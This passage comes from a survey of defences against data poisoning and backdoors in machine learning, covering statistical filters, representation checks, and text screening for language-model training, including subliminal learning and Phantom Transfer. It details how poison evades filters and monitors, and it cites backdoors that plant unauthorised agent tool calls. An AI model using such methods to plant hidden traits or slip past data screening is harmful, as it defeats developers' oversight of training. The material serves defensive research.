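Koh and colleagues found that filters defeated all the existing attacks they tried, none of which took the filters into account. They then designed attacks that did, for an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. The attacker added three poisoned records for every hundred clean ones. The defender discarded more records than that, but most of them were clean. Even with the filter that worked best against each attack, the test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews sorted into positive and negative.

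The attacks exploit two weaknesses. A few records can easily influence some filters, and grouping poisoned records together can help them pass. The nearest-neighbour filter accepts a group of poisoned records far from all the clean data, because each record has close neighbours within the group. Grouping also helps against the loss filter, because a model reduces its total loss more by fitting a group of records than by fitting a single one. For common two-class linear models, the researchers proved that if the limits set by the filter stay fixed, copies of at most two distinct records, one in each class, can achieve anything that a more varied set of accepted poisoned records can.

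The distance and slab filters have the opposite weakness. A little poison hardly moves the class centres, so the attacker can predict the filters' limits and keep every poisoned record inside them.

When the researchers removed the grouping from one of their attacks, the loss and subspace filters caught much of the poison, and the test error on Enron stayed at or below 11%. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates before filtering therefore seems worthwhile, although an attacker who expects this can vary the copies. Limiting what the attacker knows helps less. The two strongest attacks still raised the error on Enron to 16.5% and 19.0% when the attacker did not know the test data, compared with 22.6% and 23.7% when the attacker did. All three attacks were less effective against the loss filter if the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected.

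Experiments like these cannot rule out an even better attack. A year earlier, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), had worked out how to bound the damage from every attack that passes a given filter. Let $n$ be the number of clean records and $\varepsilon n$ the number of poisoned ones. Let $F$ be the set of all possible records that the filter accepts, and let $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ be the loss on a single record. The average loss on clean data after training is then at most

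$$\min_{\theta} \left[ \frac{1}{n} L(D, \theta) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(x, y; \theta) \right]$$

A loss is never negative, so adding poisoned records to the clean ones cannot lower a model's total loss. For any given model, the poison that raises this total most consists of copies of the single worst record the filter accepts, which gives the second term. Training looks for the model with the smallest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot be higher than any other model's. The researchers can therefore search for the model that makes the bound as low as possible.

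The bound is informative only under certain conditions:

- The loss on clean training data must be close to the loss on new data.
- The clean records that the filter removes must not matter much to the model.
- The loss function must be convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. This excludes training a whole neural network.
- The attacker must not be able to change the filter's limits. Steinhardt and colleagues first imagined a defender who knows the true class centres.
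- The calculation needs clean data, so it can help someone choose a filter in advance but cannot certify a dataset that may already contain poison.

When the defender knew the true centres, no attack could push the error above 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or above 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with 30 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The IMDB review task was much more vulnerable. Even with known centres, an attack with three poisoned records per hundred raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to create poisoned records that pass the filter.

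Real defenders have to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this, the image tasks were still safe with up to 5 poisoned records per 100 clean ones. With 30 per 100, the attacker could move the centres far enough to let much worse records through, and the error on the digits reached 40%. So even a modest set of trusted records is valuable if the defender calculates the centres from it.

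### Looking for groups in a model's representations

Filters on the raw data work badly against backdoors, because a sticker or a single odd pixel changes very little of a picture. A model that has learned the trigger represents it much more strongly, because the trigger predicts the label so well. A defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data and look for the poison in the model's representations of those records.

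*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which is based on the idea that a model uses different features to give clean and poisoned records the same label. It labels a clean speed limit sign correctly because of the sign's own features, and labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit because it looks like a stop sign with a sticker. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training record, groups them by label, and reduces them to a few dimensions. The defender then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the records with each label into two clusters. In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and clean records ended up in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

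The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three ways:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new model without the suspect cluster and let it label the removed records. If it labels 5 of 100 supposed speed limit signs as speed limits and 90 as stop signs, the cluster is almost certainly poisoned.
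- **Relative size.** Clean data tends to split roughly in half, whereas poison forms a small cluster. The defender needs an upper limit on how much of a class the attacker could have poisoned.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. In these tests, a score above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poison.

Reclassification takes less compute than testing records one at a time, but it only works when the poisoned records have false labels. In a clean-label backdoor attack the labels are correct, so the new model's predictions will match them and the cluster will pass.

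Spectral signatures work without dividing the records into clusters. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For all records with one label, collect the representations $r_i$ and subtract their average $\bar r$, so that they are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred representations vary most.
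4. Score each record by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \left((r_i - \bar r) \cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned records expected, and train a new model from scratch.

In a small example where each record is represented by two numbers, four clean records lie at $(1, 0)$, four at $(-1, 0)$, and two poisoned ones at $(0, 5)$. The average is $(0, 1)$. After centring, the clean records are at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the poisoned ones at $(0, 4)$. The variance is 0.8 horizontally and 4 vertically, so the main direction is vertical. Each poisoned record scores $4^2 = 16$ and each clean one scores $(-1)^2 = 1$. The defender expects two poisoned records and removes the three records with the highest scores, which are both poisoned records and one clean one.

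If the poison is instead at $(0, 1)$, the average becomes $(0, 0.2)$, and the vertical variance falls to 0.16 while the horizontal variance stays at 0.8. The main direction therefore becomes horizontal. All the clean records score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the poison looks like the safest data. The defender removes three clean records, which raises the poisoned fraction from 20% to 29%.

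The poison's distance and its share of the records determine when the direction of greatest variance turns from horizontal to vertical. If the poison makes up a fraction $p$ of the records with that label and lies at height $h$, it produces a vertical variance of $p(1-p)h^2$, which is $0.16h^2$ here. This exceeds the horizontal variance when $h$ is greater than about 2.24. Tran and colleagues prove more generally that if neither the clean nor the poisoned records have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the method separates nearly all of them whenever the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/p$. This condition requires a distance of about 5.5 in the example, which is stricter than necessary because poison at distance 5 was easy to find. The required distance grows as the poison's share shrinks, and at $p = 0.01$ it is over 24.

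The method looked very strong in 2018. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures for each label, and added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a trigger. In most runs, the method left at most a few poisoned pictures in the data. In the worst run they reported, it left 57 of 250, but the model retrained on the remaining data responded to the trigger only 2% of the time, down from 74%.

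### Correcting for the natural spread of clean data

The failure in the example also happens in practice. In *SPECTRE* (2021), Hayase, Kong and colleagues planted a one-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor completely when there were at least 512 poisoned pictures. With 64 to 256, the method mostly removed clean pictures, and the retrained model responded to the trigger more often than it would have with no defence.

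SPECTRE corrects for the natural spread of the clean data before looking for the main direction. It does this by whitening, which rescales the representations so that the clean records have the same variance in every direction. Suppose the clean records in the example also vary vertically, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Whitening leaves horizontal distances unchanged and stretches vertical ones tenfold, so poison at $(0, 1)$ moves to $(0, 10)$. The main direction is vertical again. Measured from the clean centre, the poison scores 100 and the clean records average about 1.

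The defender doesn't know which records are clean and so can't measure their spread directly. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that using the spread of all the records together doesn't work, because it makes the variance of the whole mixture, poison included, equal in every direction. The main direction is then essentially random. SPECTRE instead uses robust statistics, which limit how far a small share of bad records can shift an estimate but need a lot of data. Each label had only 5,000 pictures, while each representation had 4,096 numbers, so Hayase and colleagues first reduced the representations to far fewer dimensions. Keeping too few can lose the direction that reveals the poison, and keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable.

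SPECTRE also changes the scoring, because an attacker can use several triggers in training, each on a different group of records, so that no single direction reveals all the poisoned records. Its score combines several directions and gives more weight to those with more variance. With 250 poisoned pictures divided between two triggers, scoring by one direction left 97 of them in the data, and the combined score left 30. The defender still has to estimate the amount of poison, although the researchers report that the result is not very sensitive to this estimate.

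### How representation checks have fared since

Attackers can defeat these checks by making poisoned and clean records look alike to the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned with correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers told the detector which class to examine and let it flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) planted backdoors in small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones. The poisoned records usually had lower average spectral scores than the clean ones, and SPECTRE's results varied too much between datasets to be reliable. (The section on screening text covers how representation checks fare on subtly poisoned text.)

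However, poison that blends in tends to be unreliable or to leave traces elsewhere. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in the images and in the model's representations and parameters. Simple patches and blended patterns produced clearly separate representations. Attacks designed to avoid this produced less separation but were unreliable. With 0.3% poison, one of them worked on 92% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 but on less than 3% in each of three other datasets. Clean-label attacks left fairly small traces in the representations and parameters but changed the images more. No family of attacks left small traces in all three places, so it makes sense to combine a representation check with one that examines the inputs.

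How far an attack's representations separate from clean ones also depends on the model. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by this separation and found similar rankings for two convolutional networks, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Between one of these networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, the correlation was only 0.35, partly because some attacks barely worked on the transformer.

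Spectral signatures also depend heavily on their settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested them on models that summarize code. Each poisoned record contained harmless-looking extra code as a trigger and a false summary. After removing the flagged records, the researchers retrained the model and checked whether the trigger still worked. With 5% poison, one backdoor still worked every time under the usual settings, but only 4% of the time under the best settings the researchers could find. Better settings reduced the success rate in five of nine attack scenarios, though in one of these it fell only from 100% to 99%.

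The best settings depended on the poisoned fraction, which the defender doesn't normally know. With 1% poison, scores that combined at least ten directions cut the backdoor's average success to about 11%, while scores that used three or fewer left it at 98%. With 5% or 10% poison, using fewer directions was slightly better, though neither choice worked well on average. The researchers found the best settings by retraining and testing with the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. On a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison, improved settings halved the success of two backdoors and had no effect on a third.

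Le and colleagues also found that the detection rate is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor will survive. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of kept records that are clean. This is partly because a higher detection rate can still leave more poison behind if the dataset had more to begin with. Removing 90% of the poison from a dataset that is 10% poisoned leaves about twice as much as removing half the poison from one that is 1% poisoned.

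### Trusted records and trial training

Rejection on negative impact (RONI), a method from work on spam filters, tests a record more directly by measuring its effect on a model. The defender trains one model on a small base set and another on the same set plus the candidate record, then compares their accuracy on trusted test records. If the candidate lowers accuracy by more than a threshold, the defender rejects it.

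RONI is suited to detecting availability attacks in which each poisoned record does noticeable harm. The damage from the dictionary attack on SpamBayes shows up on almost any test set. The focused attack will probably get past RONI, because the test set is unlikely to contain anything like the one email it is meant to block. Backdoors also get past it because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the defender has no test records with the trigger. They add that methods of this kind need about as many training runs as there are records. With 50,000 records and a model that trains in an hour, this would take more than five years on one machine. Influence estimates, which the section on tracing explains, approximate the effect of a record without retraining.

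Testing one record at a time also fails, as the feature-strength measure did, when the attacker has planted more poison than the backdoor needs. The defender can reduce both problems by testing all the records from one supplier together. This takes only one run per supplier, and the combined effect of the poison is easier to measure. The test set must still contain the kind of input the attacker wants to affect.

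DUTI, short for "debugging using trusted items", starts from a small set of records whose labels an expert has checked. It looks for the smallest set of label changes in the training data that would make a retrained model's predictions match the expert's labels. Like the attacker's problem, this search is one optimisation nested inside another. If the model labels a trusted picture of a husky as a wolf, DUTI might find that changing twelve "wolf" labels on similar pictures would correct the mistake, and a reviewer would check those twelve first. The method assumes that the attacker has falsified labels and that the trusted records include some inputs affected by them, so it doesn't help against clean-label attacks, which leave no false labels to correct.

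De-Pois uses a generative network to produce more records like those in a trusted set, then trains on the enlarged set a "mimic" of the model the defender would have obtained from clean data. The defender flags records that the mimic and the suspect model treat differently. The defender does not have to specify the type of attack or the poisoned fraction, but the trusted set has to represent the clean data well. If it contains few pictures taken at night, the mimic will handle genuine night pictures badly and the defender may discard them. The method may also miss poison that a clean model would treat normally, such as a correctly labelled picture with a faint trigger.

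### Why testing one batch alone can mislead

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poisoned data has a stronger effect when mixed with clean data than when used alone. A defender who screens a new supplier's batch by training a small model on it alone and testing for unwanted behaviour could therefore miss the poison and add the batch to the main dataset.

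In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting records contain no German, so a reviewer would see only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these records alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and for none that did not. Longer training did not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 records alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

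The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers labelled 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 as sevens and marked them with a white patch. They then tested the patch on other digits, which had never carried it in training, and the classifier classified 9.8% of them as sevens. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the rise came from the contrast between pictures of 0 to 4 with and without the patch, not from the amount of data.

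The explanation is that in the poisoned batch the trigger and the task always occur together. Every record that mentions Michael is also a list of numbers, so the model can link the German signal to the task and has little reason to link it to the name. Similar clean records show the task without the signal, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the planted behaviour that appears on ordinary questions with the trigger is

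$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned records alone give about 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean records gives 37%, and adding 100,000 gives 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and the result stays at 3%.

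The real experiments broadly followed this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German. But a looser match was sometimes enough. In another test, the poisoned records were answers that cheated on the stated grading criteria, each with a system prompt asking for this. Training on these records alone led to harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when that prompt was present. Adding closely matched clean data raised the rate to 15.7%, and adding a common instruction dataset raised it to 9.7%.

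Apart from the digit classifier, the researchers tested the result only on two small language models. They fine-tuned these on data they had constructed, mostly by training a small set of added parameters, and did not test pretraining. One of the language models did learn the German backdoor without clean data once there were about 50,000 poisoned records. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean data made little difference to a backdoor.

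Still, a clean result from testing a batch alone is weak evidence that the batch is safe. Mixing it with similar records from trusted suppliers in several proportions gives a better test, because the effect was often strongest at intermediate proportions. The test questions should include names, phrases and formats that are common in the batch and rare elsewhere, such as those that identify the supplier, since any of these could be the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing the data, defenders remove or standardise templates and tags that identify a record's source. Defenders can keep the provenance information in a separate log that is never given to the model.

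## Screening text for language-model training

Many of the checks in the last section compare a record's input with its label. Text for training language models often has no label. A pretraining document is only text, and an instruction record pairs a prompt with one of many acceptable answers. For example, a reviewer would find nothing to correct in a record that answers "Recommend a film" with the name of a real film.

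The harm may instead lie in a pattern across many records. *PoisonForge* (2026), a collection of poisoning tests for language models, covers attacks that make a model put certain names into its answers for one kind of task. These attacks use no trigger, and each poisoned record looks like an ordinary prompt and answer. If an attack adds a hotel chain's name to travel answers, for example, the defender has to notice that the name appears too often.

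Researchers also use "stealthy" loosely. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use it for poison that is hard to detect and others for attacks that need little poison. They recommend measuring separately how hard it is to detect the poisoned data and the poisoned model. Text filters only help detect poisoned data, not poisoned models.

### Four kinds of text filter

The simplest filter compares word frequencies in the suspect data with those in a trusted reference dataset. For each word $w$ it calculates

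$$R(w) = \frac{f_s(w)}{f_r(w) + 1/N_r}$$

where $f_s(w)$ and $f_r(w)$ are the word's share of all words in the suspect and reference data, and $N_r$ is the size of the reference data. The term $1/N_r$ avoids division by zero when the reference lacks the word. The filter removes every record that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. If both datasets have a million words and an invented trigger word occurs 50 times in the suspect data and never in the reference, its ratio is 50. A common word that an attacker uses 10% more often than usual has a ratio of about 1.1, which is too low to stand out. This filter therefore suits backdoors with a rare trigger word and steering attacks that keep naming their subject.

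A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds unexpected. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish and out-of-place trigger strings have high perplexity, but fluent poison does not, and may score lower than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined poison hidden in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. In a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. A filter that flagged fewer than 5% of clean records caught none of the poison in the tweets and 2.8% of the poison in a set of exam questions.

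In the tweet data, a filter that removed the *least* surprising text would have worked quite well, but the defender would have to know this beforehand. In the exam questions, the poisoned and clean text overlapped too much for such a filter to help.

Defenders can also ask a language model to review each record. The model can judge meaning, so this method suits harmful answers and anything else the defender can describe. Without a good description, the model may look for the wrong thing. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the poison was unauthorised tool calls in an AI agent's transcripts. Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts but none of the tool calls. A general-purpose model with the best of several prompts flagged 22 records, one of which was poisoned. The paper suggests that a reviewer looking specifically for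 odd tool calls would probably have found them.

Poison that resembles normal material on the subject is harder to describe. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poisoned records were ordinary-looking questions and answers, and in most combinations of text and filter, the filter found none of them. The filters included three anomaly detectors and a language-model reviewer.

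Paraphrasing does not require finding the poison first. A trusted model rewrites every record, which should destroy fixed trigger phrases and any signal that depends on exact wording. It is a poor defence against steering attacks that use false claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the claim. Most paraphrases did so in the rewriting tests by Graf and colleagues.

### Subliminal learning

All four filters work only if the poison is visible somewhere in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an exception they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too. The German backdoor in the last section used the same effect.

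*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud's team that helps explain how number lists can carry a preference for owls. If the teacher and student started with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its content, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

Paraphrases can carry a preference as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A filter that checks the text's meaning would find nothing to reject in either set. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

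In Cloud's experiments, the trait did not pass between unrelated models. This would make subliminal learning a rather impractical attack, because an attacker would need to know which model the victim planned to train and generate the data with the same model.

### Does it help to know the attack?

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapted subliminal learning to work between different models and in a normal instruction dataset. The researchers instructed a language model to favour a target and be very brief, then had it write new answers for Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction records. They discarded any answer in which they could detect the preference. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to give short answers.

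The four targets in the main experiments were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The student models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and AI2's OLMo-2-13B. To measure success, the researchers asked each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean short answers named the target 0.25% of the time on average.

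Two hypothetical defenders then tried to filter the data. The uninformed defender, who knew only that poisoning was possible, compared the data's word frequencies with those in ordinary Alpaca answers. This defender also had the language model GPT-5.1-mini look for suspicious themes in up to 1,000 records, then check every record for those themes.

The informed defender had much more information. It compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset, which the same model had produced without the instruction to favour the target. The reviewing model received a description of the target, the mechanism and the generating model, along with examples of what to look for.

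The table gives the results for data written by Gemma-3. Attack success is the average over the 16 combinations of student and target.

| Filter | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51% |
| Random removal of a tenth | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | not reported | 53% |
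| Language-model review, uninformed | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | 53% |
| Language-model review, informed | 1.4–5.8% | not reported | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | – | 36% |

When the reviewer didn't know about the attack, it flagged a larger share of the clean dataset than of any poisoned one. When it did know, it caught more of the poison for every target but still missed at least 94%. The attack's success rate was 5 points higher after random removal than with no filter, so differences of that size are probably due to chance. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, but it didn't do so reliably. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Reagan from 76% to 24%, while the same model's preference for the UK rose from 46% to 52%.

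The informed reviewer found records with some connection to the target. In the Catholicism data, it flagged an answer that recommended *Silence*, a film about Jesuit missionaries. In the UK data, it flagged an answer that gave "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid. Removing such records hardly changed the result, so the preference must also come from records with no connection a reader would recognise.

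In a separate test, Draganov and colleagues found that data openly praising the target can transfer the preference less well. They altered a model's internal activations to make it write such answers, then trained students on the answers without filtering them. In most settings, the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. Open praise may therefore be the wrong feature to filter for.

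A different or stronger reviewer might improve on these low detection rates. When the researchers prepared the poison, they gave GPT-5.1-mini an explanation of the attack and used it to discard suspicious answers. The informed defender then used the same model for nearly the same job, so the researchers had already removed most of what it was likely to find. Still, a real attacker can also test poison against popular models before releasing it. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could see a pattern.

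Five more defences brought the total to eleven, counting random removal. Four of them used representations of the text, including the clustering and spectral methods from the last section, and the attack on GPT-4.1 mini still worked against all four.

The fifth gave the defender examples of the actual poison. The researchers trained a small language model to sort records into five classes: clean, or poisoned in favour of one of the four targets. Its accuracy was roughly 30% according to the paper's main text and 40% according to an appendix; random guessing would give 20%. They removed every record it did not classify as clean and trained GPT-4.1 mini on the rest.

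| Target | Success with no filter | Success after the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 36% |

The pro-Stalin data was also the easiest for the classifier to recognise. The smaller training set probably does not explain the drop to zero, because 9,346 pro-Stalin records remained, compared with 4,266 for the UK.

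A classifier that is nearly useless for deciding which records to delete may still help a defender judge a whole dataset. Suppose it labels 20% of clean records "Reagan" and 25% of the records in a pro-Reagan dataset. In 10,000 records, it would apply that label about 2,000 times if the data were clean and 2,500 times if they were poisoned, and chance typically changes the count by only about 40. The defender could therefore reject the dataset without identifying any poisoned records, but would still need examples of this kind of poison to train the classifier.

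### How far the result reaches

The filters did work against several other attacks, including a conventional backdoor with the trigger word "BadMagick". The uninformed defender's two filters each caught all of the backdoor's poisoned records. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean records, and the reviewer flagged 6% of them.

Knowing the attack helped greatly when the poison could be described. Draganov and colleagues tested filters on a dataset of individually harmless facts that together make a model adopt the persona of Hitler. Both informed filters caught every poisoned record, with false-positive rates of at most 0.07%. On another dataset, whose poison involved Israeli dishes, the informed reviewer caught every poisoned record but the word-frequency filter caught none. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that encode the answer to a multiple-choice question as an innocent reply,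 such as the name of a flower. When its instructions included the code, a reviewer based on GPT-5 removed all 1,035 poisoned records for each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

Phantom Transfer is different because a full description of the attack doesn't include a rule for recognising a poisoned record. Draganov and colleagues don't know which features of the text carry the preference. They suggest that models learn similar associations between words and subjects during pretraining, which would explain why the preference passes between model families and survives paraphrasing.

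The main datasets were also entirely poisoned, so the success rates after filtering may be too pessimistic for mixed data. Methods that look for an unusual minority, such as clustering, had no clean majority to compare it with. Filtering could only make these datasets smaller, whereas deleting poison from a mixed dataset also lowers the poisoned fraction. The low detection rates are stronger evidence, because the informed reviewer judged each record against a description of the attack and did not need a clean majority.

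A fully poisoned dataset is a realistic threat for a developer who downloads an instruction set from a stranger and fine-tunes on it alone, but much less so for one who combines many sources. The researchers tested one mixture, with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean records, that planted a backdoor. The trained models favoured Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan, and the effect persisted after the informed review and after paraphrasing.

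The attack is also hard to control, so an attacker with a particular target in mind could easily fail. In tests with 30 public figures, the largest Gemma-3 model named the person favoured by its training data 38 to 54 points more often for six of them and no more often for seven.

### Why the poisoned fraction mattered

Phantom Transfer depended on the fraction of records that were poisoned, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a near-constant number of documents. For Gemma-3 and Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned records with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 with 6,000, and both sets were 40% poisoned.

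The likely reason is that this version of the attack has no trigger to distinguish poisoned records from clean ones. The clean records contain answers to the same kinds of prompt without the hidden preference, so training on each one moves the model back towards neutral. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result for ordinary subliminal learning, in which the trait nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

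The kind of prompt also mattered. The model named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to moderately open ones. A request for a story leaves the teacher far more choices than a sum does, so the answer can show more of the teacher's preference. A defender with a limited budget could start by having a trusted model write new answers to the most open-ended prompts. This would probably not remove the attack completely, because poisoned answers to narrow questions also strengthened it.

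Adding trusted data is another possible defence, but it can backfire if the poison has a trigger. Clarke and colleagues kept the training set for their German backdoor at 30,000 records and varied the poisoned fraction. The backdoor was strongest at 30% poison, where it worked 58.7% of the time, and it weakened at very low fractions. A defender who doesn't know whether there is a trigger can't assume that a moderate amount of clean data will help.

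### Poison in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer, and developers often train them on published collections of these traces. Earlier attacks on this kind of data usually combined a trigger with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer, so checking the answers could expose them. The attack in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) changed only the traces, leaving the questions the same and the final answers correct.

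The planted behaviour appeared on a different subject from the poisoned records. For example, altered traces for organic chemistry problems could make a model recommend a particular product when someone asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in tests covering advertising, conceptual errors and insecure code. Searching the training data for privacy questions would not find the poisoned records in this example, because they were about chemistry.

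Models trained on the poisoned data also improved by 10% to 15% on three standard reasoning benchmarks. A developer who chooses datasets by benchmark score would therefore have a reason to keep this one. Neither checking the answers nor measuring overall accuracy would reveal the poisoning.

Perplexity filtering did not work. Language-model reviewers detected the poison to a meaningful extent, but only at settings that also removed a large share of the clean traces. This is still a better result for the defender than Phantom Transfer, since the traces contain something a reviewer can notice. Reviewing them also requires a lot of reading, because a single trace can run to thousands of tokens, and Chaudhari and colleagues list one public collection with 5.7 million records.

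### Looking for the hidden trait instead of the poisoned records

No published filter seems to have stopped Phantom Transfer by identifying its poisoned records. Researchers studying subliminal learning have made more progress by examining the dataset as a whole to predict what trait a model would learn from it.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that a hidden instruction, such as "You love cats", produced the data. They search for the instruction $s$ that makes the dataset's answers $y$ to its prompts $x$ most likely, while leaving the model's parameters $\theta$ unchanged:

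$$\min_{s} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

With unlimited, unfiltered data, the true instruction gives the lowest possible value. No search can try every instruction, so SALVE first finds a list of numbers that does the same job as an instruction. It then prompts the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. When the data were number lists from teacher models with a strong preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other search methods never did.

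SALVE also recovered traits from real preference data that researchers had selected to encourage flattery or harmful behaviour. A defender can use it without suspecting a particular trait beforehand. An earlier attempt, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), found a signal of the trait in a model's gradients, but concluded that its researchers would probably not have recognised the signal without already knowing the trait.

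STIFLE, the method of Egan and colleagues, needs several datasets from the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each and records how its parameters change. A hidden trait should change them in much the same way every time, while the skills that the datasets teach should vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

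$$\hat u \;\propto\; S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose three datasets change a skill by 2, 6 and 10 units and the trait by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. The average change is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 10.67 and 0.02, and the covariance is zero. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.56 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

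The researchers tried this on ten kinds of data with hidden animal preferences, each time estimating the direction from nine kinds and testing it on the tenth. Removing the right amount of that direction from the new model's parameters eliminated the preference while preserving the model's performance on the task. Moving the parameters far along the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a defender can identify the trait from them.

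All these tests used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and harmless preferences that were present in every dataset. A backdoor might not produce such a consistent change. The method also assumes the defender can get varied data from one teacher, which is easier for a company that trains on its own models' output than for one that has downloaded a single file.

Some traits may only become visible after training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined a trait that made a model favour a certain token, with the direct evidence masked in the training signal. Comparing the trained student model's token probabilities with those of students trained without the trait identified the token, but blocking the trait still required knowing what it was.

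## Examining the trained model for planted behaviour

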